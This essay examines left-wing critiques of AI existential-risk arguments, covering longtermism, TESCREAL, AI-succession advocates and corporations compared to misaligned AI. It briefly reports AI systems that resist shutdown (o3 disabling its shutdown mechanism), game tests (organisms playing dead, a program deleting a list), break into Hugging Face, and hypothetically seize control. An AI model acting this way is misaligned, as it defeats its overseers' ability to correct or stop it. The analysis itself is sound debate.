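Left-wing critics object most to longtermism, because it seems to put a price on people who are alive now. Suppose a donor has $1 million. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can save a life for about $5,000, so the money would save 200 people. The donor could instead fund research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion, or 10<sup>-12</sup>. On Bostrom's estimate that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, the research would save

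10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-12</sup> = 10<sup>4</sup>,

or 10,000 lives in expectation. It beats the nets by fifty to one, although it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

The 200 people are mostly young children in Africa, and the donor is probably rich and lives elsewhere. Critics think a theory is mistaken if it implies that the donor should let the children die, especially if it also makes the donor's own interest in technology the most important cause in the world. They cite passages that seem to confirm this. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country could be "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, because richer people's work does more to shape the future. Beckstead later ran the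 Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in 2022.

Longtermism counts every life equally, whether present or future. Critics sometimes describe it as valuing a future person more than a living one, but it gives the future more weight only because the future could contain so many more people. Beckstead therefore reaches a very inegalitarian conclusion from an egalitarian premise. A socialist who accepts that premise has to find the mistake elsewhere in the argument.

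One candidate is the figure of one in a trillion, which nobody has measured. If the research instead lowers the risk by one in a hundred trillion, it saves 100 lives in expectation, and the nets save more. No study could distinguish between these two figures, so the choice depends on the donor's guess.

*High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), by the philosopher David Thorstad, raises a further difficulty. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in every century. If humanity survives this one, it can expect to last only about ten more. With a billion people living in each century, that makes 10<sup>10</sup> future lives instead of 10<sup>16</sup>, and the research saves a hundredth of a life. The more dangerous the world is, the less the future is worth, unless the danger is temporary. Longtermists usually answer that it is, and that a civilisation that survives the arrival of superintelligence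 will be far safer afterwards. They may be right, but the calculation then depends on a prediction about the next billion years.

### How the field grew

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community that produces knowledge together and shares standards for judging it. To study how this community recruits and works, they examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations and bring the community's ideas with them.

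Under this argument, a belief could spread without anyone being dishonest. A student might read on a forum that AI is the most important problem in the world, get career advice from a charity in the same network, win a grant from its donors and publish a forecast that other members cite. Each step looks to the student like independent confirmation, though it may not be. Rich donors matter because they pay for most of the steps.

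The competitions are harder to interpret. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI, in either direction. Few political movements pay people to refute them. But the fund itself would have judged whether an entry had changed its estimates, and a sceptical sociologist with a different idea of evidence would have had to argue in probabilities to compete.

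Many fields recruit through networks and depend on a few large funders. Climate science does too, and it is still right about the climate, partly because outsiders can check its forecasts against measured temperatures. Ahmed and colleagues give a reason to ask for similar checks on AI safety, which were scarce when they wrote. By 2026 there were more, including the Hugging Face investigation and the tests at Britain's AI Security Institute.

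### What the academic papers assume

In *AI going rogue?*, a review from Karlsruhe, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined published arguments about AI and existential risk. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and kept 81 after removing 45 duplicates and the papers that didn't fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to see how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and which material and political conditions it took into account.

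Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined dangerous AI by mental states such as consciousness or self-awareness, and assumed that machines would attain them. Others gave numerical estimates for events that nobody knows how to predict. One author gave a 5 per cent chance of AGI within a few years and added that it would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make their authors seem objective and imply that somebody must act.

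Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, electricity, investors and governments. They portrayed AI as an agent that kept getting more capable by itself. Socialists will value this finding most, because it shows that the papers left out everyone who owns, finances or builds the machines. Thorstad, one of the few exceptions, argued that limits on shrinking transistors and declining research productivity would slow progress long before any intelligence explosion.

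The finding about consciousness weakens those papers more than the case for worry, because an unconscious system could still plan and act. Chips and power stations are missing from the papers partly because Bareis and colleagues left out books, reports and blogs, where much of the field publishes. Epoch AI, for example, released a long study in August 2024 on whether shortages of electricity, chips or data would stop AI from growing before 2030. Bareis and colleagues also seldom report how many of the 81 papers made a given mistake, so readers can't tell which mistakes were common.

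The review is less careful in its political claims than in its reading. It names Marc Andreessen among those who "stem from the Longtermist movement", and says that he, Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen listed existential risk among the enemies of progress, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Because the review assumes a single ideology, it groups opponents of the existential risk argument with its supporters.

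### Origins and truth

Julian Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society when he helped found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, but that has no bearing on whether the species it protects are endangered. Leading British socialists of the early twentieth century, including Sidney and Beatrice Webb and George Bernard Shaw, also supported eugenics. If descent from eugenicists discredits AI safety, it also discredits much of the Labour Party's intellectual history.

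The history of an idea can still matter if it shaped the current argument, and Gebru and Torres have a good case about the word "intelligence". In 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The first version of their paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by psychologists who were defending claims made in *The Bell Curve*, a book notorious for what it says about race and IQ. The idea of a single scale, with mice at the bottom, people in the middle and machines at the top, owes something to that tradition. But the loss-of-control argument doesn't need this scale, and some of the papers in the Karlsruhe review instead describe systems that outperform people at particular things, such as hacking, planning and persuasion.

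The fear is also older than most of the bundle, and one of its early proponents was on the political left. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in the journal Science in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. In 1949 he had written to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, to warn that automatic factories would put the union's members out of work and to offer his help.

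### One bundle or several

The writer Ozy Brennan replied to Gebru and Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan describes the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative.

Gebru and Torres's label is a much better guide to the movements' past than to what anyone now believes. The same few people appear in several of the movements. Bostrom co-founded an international transhumanist association in 1998 and later supplied the theory of existential risk, and he and Yudkowsky had both written for the extropians' mailing list. But effective altruists have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on malaria nets, which don't advance the colonisation of space. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on advanced AI, and wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue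 data centre, while Andreessen wants as little regulation as possible. Gebru and Torres can reply that these are disagreements within one tradition, but that shared origin gives a legislator little help in choosing between a ban and a free market.

In a guide based on the paper, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. This makes the claim fairer but harder to test. If someone can serve an ideology without knowing it or believing most of it, it's hard to say what evidence would show that they don't serve it.

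James Hughes, a socialist and transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh also replied from the left, arguing in 2023 that Gebru and Torres had left socialists out of the history of transhumanism. The physicist J. D. Bernal, a Marxist and for a time a member of the British Communist Party, imagined in 1929 that people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and live in space. He expected everyone to own the machinery. Alexander Bogdanov, a rival of Lenin among the early Bolsheviks, hoped to delay old age with blood transfusions and died in 1928 after one of his own experiments. Transhumanism may now be an ideology of the wealthy, but wealth does not define it.

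### Worry without longtermism

If there is one chance in a thousand that AI will kill everyone alive, the expected number of deaths is about eight million, even without counting future generations. That is roughly 13 times the number of people who die of malaria each year. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, both sympathetic to longtermism, argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments use for road safety, already justifies far more spending on such risks than governments now make. The probability still needs to be supported, and a sceptic can reject it, but that is a dispute about evidence, which calling the other side longtermist doesn't settle.

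Longtermism makes a difference when the probabilities are tiny, or when someone has to choose between a disaster that kills most people and one that kills everybody. It also favors developing AI more slowly, which its critics seldom mention. About 60 million people die every year, so someone who counts only people alive today and expects superintelligence to cure most diseases could rationally accept a sizeable risk to get it soon. By contrast, Bostrom calculated in 2003 that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who wants to slow AI companies down therefore has less reason to object to longtermist reasoning than it seems.

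### AI as humanity's successor

Some people in the AI industry think it would be fine, or even good, if AI replaced us. The best-known is reportedly Google co-founder Larry Page. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page had argued with Elon Musk at a party and called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Musk worried about humanity, Page accused him of being "speciesist". Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute and Musk has funded it, so the evidence of Page's views is second-hand and comes mainly from his opponents.

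Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the method of training systems by reward, has been much more open. In a 2023 talk he said that succession to AI was inevitable, that AI systems might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he argued that humanity has no single authority that could stop the research, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. The last step is doubtful, since the most intelligent people don't run most governments. Even if all four steps were true, they would show only that AI will replace us, not that it should. Sutton thinks we may regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, but parents don't usually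 expect their children to bring the family to an end.

Sam Altman's position is less clear. In a 2017 blog post he guessed that humanity would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with the machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system.) Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the merge, his good outcome, would also end the species, because people who had uploaded their minds would no longer be human. It quotes him saying in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. But Altman wrote in the 2017 post that a merge could take many forms, including people becoming close friends with a chatbot, which Truthdig sets aside rather quickly. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

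The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* makes a more socialist objection, about who would own the computers that run the uploaded minds. It argues that the rich already live behind gates and would never let the masses join them, so the digital afterlife "is not for the 99.9 percent". Public ownership of the computers would meet this objection but not Truthdig's, because if uploading kills the person, offering it as a free public service would only kill more people.

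Most people in mainstream AI safety oppose the believers in succession, some fiercely. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, quoted Sutton's remarks in a 2023 survey of catastrophic risks written with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The survey discusses such views under malicious use, because someone who holds them might deliberately release a dangerous system. Others are more open to the idea of AI successors. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the main technique for training chatbots on human feedback, wrote in 2018 that one of the most important questions in moral philosophy was which AI systems would make good successors. Two philosophers in the Karlsruhe corpus, Lavazza and Vilaça, propose humanoid robots as "heirs" who could carry on the best of humanity if we die out.

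The intelligent life that Bostrom's original definition protects needn't be human. His 2002 paper counts it as an existential disaster if people survive but can never "develop into posthumanity". A world that voted to stay human for ever could qualify, even if its people lived well for a billion years. Here Gebru and Torres have found transhumanism in the argument itself as well as in its history. Safety researchers who care only about keeping people alive and in charge don't need that part of the definition, and many seem to have dropped it.

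### Sanders and the billionaires' plans

Bernie Sanders has taken up the attack on transhumanism, but without earlier critics' disbelief in existential risk from AI. In October 2026, after Musk expressed concern about AI's feelings, Sanders replied that we should worry about "the pain that AI could cause humanity" (Common Dreams, *'Humans First'*, 2026). Days later he published a column in The Atlantic. According to a Ukrainian account of the column (InternetUA, *Сенатор США звинуватив технологічних мільярдерів у планах замінити людство*, 2026), he called AI an existential threat and said that Silicon Valley's richest men were ready to hand the planet to machines.

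He repeated the case in a video speech that the Egyptian press covered in November. According to Shorouk News' *السيناتور الأمريكي بيرني ساندرز*, he asked whether people should keep controlling the planet's fate or let machines replace them, and blamed the second idea on transhumanism, once a fringe belief in Silicon Valley. He quoted Altman on the merge and a post in which Musk described spreading superintelligence through the universe as a great success for its "biological bootloader". He recalled that Peter Thiel, when asked whether humanity should endure, hesitated before reluctantly saying yes. Sanders called such plans absurd and irresponsible, and asked for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

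Sanders cited Pope Leo XIV in support, who had warned in his first encyclical, in May 2026, against a vision that reduces people to data or cogs, and said that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. According to Sanders, Thiel responded by calling the Pope an agent of the Chinese communists. Sanders also cited polls in which 74 per cent of Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies and 73 per cent feared that AI could threaten human survival. Most people don't hope to become something other than human, but if that last figure is right, the fear of extinction is no longer an ideology of the wealthy, whatever it was when Bostrom wrote.

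The speech is less fair to some of its targets than to others. Sanders included Dario Amodei for saying that nobody knows whether AI models are conscious, and Amodei's colleague Chris Olah for raising the possibility with the Vatican. But people can wonder whether a machine can suffer without wanting it to replace us, just as they can campaign against factory farming without wanting animals to replace us.

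Sanders relies on some of the same circle for his evidence. In his Senate speech of 2 December, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, he quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's remark that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Sutton could have said the same thing with approval, but Sanders meant it as a warning. He could use the remark because he thinks the ideology helps explain why the companies keep building AI, and he doesn't treat it as a reason to doubt the danger.

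*Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle* (Hayward, 2026), a New Statesman profile, describes Sanders as a rare progressive who is grappling with how AI will change society. He gives two explanations for what technology leaders do, but he doesn't separate them. He says the leaders want to replace humanity and that they are obsessed with money and power. If money is enough to explain what they do, their transhumanism matters little, and a company run by people without those beliefs would build the same machines. If the beliefs matter, taking the companies away from their shareholders wouldn't be enough, because the engineers who hold those beliefs would still work there.

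## The argument that profit-seeking is the misaligned system

Many socialists think the profit motive is enough to explain what AI companies do, whatever their founders believe about transhumanism. They often add that people who fear a machine with the wrong goal have overlooked the corporation, which they see as an existing example. This can be an analogy, in which a corporation pursues profit regardless of harm, much as a misaligned AI would pursue its own goal. It can also be a causal claim that competition for profit makes companies more likely to build dangerous AI. The causal claim could be true even if the analogy is poor, and it matters more for policy.

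### Corporations as slow AI

Two science fiction writers popularised the analogy in December 2017. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology start-ups already behaved like this, because they try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors without asking whether that is a good idea. He called the ability to ask that question "insight". He wrote that the people who run companies presumably have it, but capitalism requires them to replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

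In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A company has goals, and it can replace any member of its staff, including the chief executive. It may exist to make cars or beer, but if it doesn't bring in money, it will go bust or a bigger company will take it over. Stross compared this need for money to instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with different final goals pursue some of the same means. His example was the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. He said this system kills about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars.

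Karl Marx described a similar pressure in *Capital Volume One* (1867). In simple exchange, people sell one thing to buy another that they need, and stop when they have it. A capitalist starts with money (M), buys labour and materials, and sells the resulting commodities (C) for more money (M′). Because the sequence M–C–M′ begins and ends with money, it has no natural stopping point. Marx attributed the endless pursuit of profit to the way capital circulates rather than to the greed of particular owners.

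Chiang didn't think the analogy made AI more worrying. He accepted that the fear of superintelligence was probably sincere, but thought the people who had it had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) attributes a similar view to Stross, that technology billionaires project fears of their own businesses onto computers. A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams repeated the idea, calling the nightmare of superintelligence "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up".

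The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog has many readers in the safety camp, replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligent machines would both be non-human optimisers, which pursue a goal and ignore the rest of what people value. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. However, he rejected the use of this resemblance as evidence that AI is safe. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but the existence of stars doesn't show that nobody will ever build a fusion plant.

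A commenter answered that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. This is only partly right, because Chiang also wrote that he wasn't worried about a superintelligent AI "waking up". Alexander's logic is sound, and the analogy may count against Chiang's conclusion. If organisations made up of people with consciences can do so much damage pursuing one goal, a more capable system with no people in it might do more.

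### How far the comparison holds

Corporations' goals are only roughly comparable to those of a misaligned superintelligence. Stross said that companies have several agendas at once, including expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Taxes, laws and shareholder votes can also change what a company does, whereas the superintelligence in Bostrom's account protects its final goal from change. But it isn't clear that today's language models have a single final goal either, so corporations may resemble real AI systems more closely than the strawberry-picking AI does.

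The difference in speed makes AI look worse than corporations. Companies are slow, yet the law often can't keep up with them. The European Union's rule on cookie notices came into effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors. The European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company was founded. Stross expected regulators to fall even further behind software that changes faster than any company.

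The comparison between companies and misaligned AI is weakest where companies depend on people. A company's staff can leak documents or resign, and it needs living customers, so it has nothing to gain from human extinction. Chiang conceded that corporations "don't operate autonomously". But this dependence is shrinking. Stross noted that companies relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half, and have been automating their work at an increasing pace this century. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy told Jacobin that a maximally efficient market economy wouldn't involve people at all, because "humans are just very inefficient creatures for making money".

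In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how such an economy might come about, in a scenario he called the production web. In it, companies automate their management as well as their labour. The most automated firms outcompete the others and trade mainly with each other, and in time they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. This happens without any single system turning against its owner. Because AI runs these corporations, they are a case of misaligned AI rather than just an analogy for it.

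Governments and markets can shut companies down. By Stross's figures, a typical large American company lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 today. The British Parliament took over the East India Company's territory in 1858, even though the company had ruled much of India with an army of some 200,000 soldiers. But this came a century after the company conquered Bengal, where a famine in 1770 killed millions of its subjects. Parliament needed only to change the law, because a company exists only if the law recognises it, whereas a computer program keeps running even if it loses its legal status.

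People could also refuse to switch off a profitable AI. Garrison Lovely wrote in Jacobin that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange than such an AI. In both cases, the owners and customers who depended on the system would be the obstacle, even if the system did nothing to resist.

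### Lovely's argument about competition

Chiang later moved closer to the causal claim. He said in an interview that most fears about technology are "best understood as fears or anxiety about how capitalism will use technology", according to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. He still doubted that AI could improve itself without limit. Lovely's long essay in Jacobin is the fullest left-wing case from someone who takes that possibility seriously.

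Lovely argues that profit-seeking companies will keep "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". His main example is Google, which declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google then accepted more risk and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of its staff, one of whom had called it "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told an interviewer that cutting corners on safety was largely what drove AI development, and that he didn't think intentions particularly mattered under such intense competition.

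Lovely also describes how investors change a laboratory's purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all began as independent organisations with a mission. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions, but Google raised their pay and they stayed. A developer at one of the leading laboratories told Lovely that its leaders mostly wanted profits as a way to raise money, and that the investors then pressed for profits. Sam Altman acknowledged the problem in 2021, saying that with very powerful AI "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely".

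Profit affects what companies build as well as how fast they build it. Companies can earn more from a system that carries out a job by itself than from one that only answers questions. Days before the OpenAI board fired him in 2023, Altman said that he would make the company's agents "more and more powerful", and spoke of the business value of doing so. Lovely correctly predicted that market pressure would push companies into giving AI more autonomy. The systems that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were agents.

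The essay shows that competition made companies hurry, but not how much danger this added. Bard embarrassed Google but wasn't a threat. Companies have also held products back. Anthropic had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT and chose not to launch it. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and her co-authors praised Anthropic in a paper for avoiding "frantic corner-cutting". But OpenAI started the race anyway, which supports Lovely's argument better than Bard does because it shows how little one careful company can achieve alone.

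Lovely concludes that the conflict is "capitalism versus humanity", with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society on the other. His own reporting suggests a less clear division. When the board fired Altman, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The firing had disrupted a sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. We can't tell how many of them were motivated by the money, but workers who own part of a company may want it to grow as much as any investor does.

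### Who bears the loss

The externalised risk that Lovely describes is a familiar problem in economics, and an invented example shows how large it could become. Suppose a firm can release an AI system that has a 95% chance of earning it $1 trillion and a 5% chance of causing $1,000 trillion of damage. The firm's shareholders have limited liability, which Stross describes as a later addition to the company law of 1844. If the firm fails, they don't have to pay its remaining debts, so they lose only what they invested, which in this example is at most $1 trillion.

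| | If all goes well (95%) | If disaster follows (5%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owners | +$1 trillion | −$1 trillion | +$0.90 trillion |
| Society, including the owners | +$1 trillion | −$1,000 trillion | −$49.05 trillion |

The release is a good bet for the owners but a very bad one for society. The owners would accept any chance of disaster below 50 per cent, while society should refuse anything above about 0.1 per cent. The owners would also spend too little on safety. A precaution that reduced the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would be worth about $40 trillion to society, but the owners would pay at most $80 billion for it.

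The example leaves out what other people gain if the system works. If their gains exceeded about $52 trillion, nearly half of the world's annual output, the release would be worth the risk even for society. The example also leaves out the risk to the owners' own lives. Limited liability wouldn't protect them from extinction, so they have a personal reason to be careful, though a selfish owner would consider only their own life rather than all eight billion. The example therefore best fits a disaster that leaves survivors, who could sue.

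Some lawyers in mainstream AI safety want to close this gap without changing who owns the firms. Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and that developers should have to carry insurance. A socialist could object that the shareholders would still make the decision. But public officials can't pay for a $1,000 trillion disaster either, and governments sometimes widen the gap on purpose. For example, American law has since 1957 limited what the operator of a nuclear power station must pay after an accident.

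### Mainstream accounts of the race

Mainstream AI safety has its own theory of why well-meaning people build dangerous things, usually called race dynamics. Its best-known popular version is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste wipes out all their profits. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each makes $700. But a farmer who turns his filter off makes $999, while everyone else drops to $699. Every farmer has a reason to do the same, and if they all do, nobody makes anything.

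Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has its own level of skill and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the world's safety depends on the precautions that team took. The danger grows as the teams become more hostile, and it can grow when more teams enter. More surprisingly, it can grow when teams know how far along their rivals are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skip a precaution.

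ARCHES, a research agenda that Critch and David Krueger published in 2020, lists unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to an existential catastrophe. Critch and Krueger also argue that aligning each system with its own user isn't enough, because many obedient systems working for different people could still interact in ways that harm everyone. This is close to the left-wing view that a society can be irrational even when everyone in it behaves sensibly.

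The mainstream theory treats profit as one of several things that people race for. Alexander's examples include arms races between countries, and the teams in the mathematical model could be armies or universities. A Marxist might still call the theory a description of capitalism that avoids the word, since the fish farmers are competing for profit. The two views also lead to different remedies. A liberal would pass a law that made every farm run its filter, while a socialist might put the whole lake under one public owner. Alexander hoped that people would build a superintelligence that shared human values and could permanently end such traps. Most socialists would find this bizarre, and a practical problem is that somebody would have to solve the alignment problem in the middle of a race.

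### Marxists who accept the danger

Some revolutionary socialists have taken the danger of superintelligence seriously after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Workers Power's *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a review by a British Trotskyist group, calls their case compelling. It explains that developers adjust billions of numbers until a model gives good answers, without understanding what those numbers do, and that such a model could acquire goals its developers never chose. As evidence that a model might resist being switched off, it cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 disabled its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The review doesn't mention that the rate fell to 7 in 100 when the researchers explicitly told the model to allow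 the shutdown.

The review goes wrong when it brings in capitalism. It credits Yudkowsky and Soares with the view that alignment is impossible while capitalists and the profit motive have a monopoly on AI. But the sentence it quotes from their book is about "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", which would include a workers' council. The review's own account of the problem, that AI systems grow in ways nobody fully understands, doesn't depend on who owns them. Workers Power could argue more modestly that profit makes companies prefer methods that work quickly to methods that people can understand. That may be true, though nobody outside the companies has yet found an understandable method that produces equally capable systems.

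In *Book Review*, published on the website of the Communist Party of Australia (Marxist–Leninist), Alex M and Duncan B (2026) are less convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Alex M thinks it relies on assertion and poor analogies, and borrows several objections from the philosopher William MacAskill. One is that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse an AI that sometimes fails to do what its user wanted with one that tries to disempower humanity. Marxist–Leninists rarely rely on a founder of effective altruism, and Alex M's doing so suggests that people can judge these arguments without following a party line.

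Even so, Alex M and Duncan B accept that superintelligence might end humanity. Duncan B's main reason is the character of the people building it, such as Musk, who he thinks won't care about the consequences as long as they are first. This explanation is oddly un-Marxist, since Marx thought competition would force a kinder owner to behave in much the same way.

Both reviews reject the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, under which governments would monitor all computing power capable of training or running powerful AI and could attack data centres that broke the rules. Workers Power calls the plan utopian and dangerous, and wants workers to take over the laboratories. The Australian reviewers write that "the only solution remains socialist revolution". Neither review explains why a revolution would be more likely than a treaty, or whether it would come soon enough if superintelligence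 arrives within ten years.

### When states race

The Marxist reviewers reject the treaty partly because governments are racing too. Workers Power writes that profit and "great power imperialist competition" are driving the AI arms race, and Duncan B doubts that any country will want to fall behind. This makes their own explanation harder to defend, because ending the profit motive wouldn't end the race if states would compete without it.

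Marxists attribute competition between states to capitalism, following Lenin, who argued in 1916 that the great powers fight over markets and raw materials on behalf of their capitalists. In AI, commercial and national competition do reinforce each other. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that one danger of slowing down was that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", which made his company's commercial interest look like a national one. But states raced for weapons long before capitalism, and socialist states have done so since. The Soviet Union and China, both socialist states with nuclear weapons, fought along their border in 1969.

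The Soviet record also shows that a state can take terrible risks without a profit motive. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Workers Power cites Chernobyl as an example of deadly engineering failure but doesn't mention that the state, rather than a private company, built and ran the reactor. A Trotskyist would answer that unaccountable officials ran the Soviet Union, not its workers. That is a reasonable answer, but it changes the claim, because the danger would then come from decision-makers who don't answer to the people at risk, and profit-seeking would be only one way to produce them.

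Lovely is more optimistic about states. He quotes Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who said that competition with China "isn't a strong enough reason not to regulate AI". Jacobin also cites a 2023 article by Toner and two political scientists, who reported that Chinese researchers thought their language models were two or three years behind the best American ones. Because Chinese labs relied heavily on adapting foreign research, a slowdown in the United States would probably have slowed them too. This argument became weaker in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time.

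A race between two governments may be easier to stop than one among a dozen companies in several countries. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missiles, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The biological weapons treaty of the same year had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it. Yudkowsky told Jacobin that he wanted all advanced AI hardware kept in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with no exception for armies. Large data centres are much easier to find than biological weapons. But such a treaty could also work between capitalist countries, provided they enforced it against their own companies.

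### The economic alignment problem

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further than Lovely, arguing that aligning AI with human values "means first aligning our economic system with these values". They work in post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of GDP growth. In their view, companies that develop advanced AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth will train it to pursue exponential growth too, and it might come to treat people as resources to exploit.

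The part of the argument about training is weak. Developers train language models to predict text and then reward them for useful answers and completed tasks, not for raising GDP. A growth economy influences which tasks companies choose, but that doesn't give the model the economy's goal. An engineer in a socialist country who trained a model to pass programming tests would have the same reason to worry about what else it had learned as an engineer in a capitalist one.

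O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to "satisfice" instead of optimise, which means meeting several minimum standards at once, such as enough food and a stable climate, without pushing any one to the extreme. They propose the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" as a guide. Its inner ring marks what people need, its outer ring marks what the planet can bear, and a good economy stays between the two. They find it harder to imagine an AI going disastrously wrong with this goal than with maximising GDP.

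The idea has some basis in safety research, where several people have looked for alternatives to maximising. But Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that even a limited goal can have unlimited consequences. Suppose an AI has to make sure that everyone has enough. It might have a 99 per cent chance of success using modest means, and a 99.9 per cent chance if it also controlled the world's farms and armies. Unless its designers have specified how much certainty is enough, it has a reason to take control. It could also reduce the population, since fewer people are easier to feed. O'Neill and colleagues would rightly say that they don't mean this, but alignment research began with the problem of getting machines to do what people mean.

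O'Neill and colleagues' other proposals are better because they don't depend on the theory about growth. One is to limit the energy data centres use or the computing power companies may use, which would slow the largest training runs whatever the systems' goals. They also prefer specialised tools to agents that act by themselves, and cite Yoshua Bengio's plan for a "scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't try to change it. Companies have a commercial reason to resist this, since they most want to sell agents. To weaken that incentive, O'Neill and colleagues would turn the leading laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or replace them with a public research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

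They list five reasons to expect less risk in a post-growth economy, including a weaker race between companies and less inequality. All five are plausible, but none is based on a test or model of AI risk. A country that adopted such an economy alone would also still face rivals that hadn't.

### Whether a public developer would face the same problem

AI systems have done things their designers didn't want even where nobody was trying to make money. Lovely mentions a program that was meant to eliminate the sorting errors in a list and did so by deleting the list. In another case, a researcher found that simulated organisms had learned to "play dead" during a safety test, which kept him from removing them. Academics reported both cases, and in each the system did what earned a high score instead of what the researchers wanted.

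These failures did no harm, because nobody had released the programs and the researchers could correct the test and start again. A public laboratory with no rival could take as long as it needed to do the same with more powerful systems. Ownership could therefore greatly affect the danger even if it didn't affect the technical problem.

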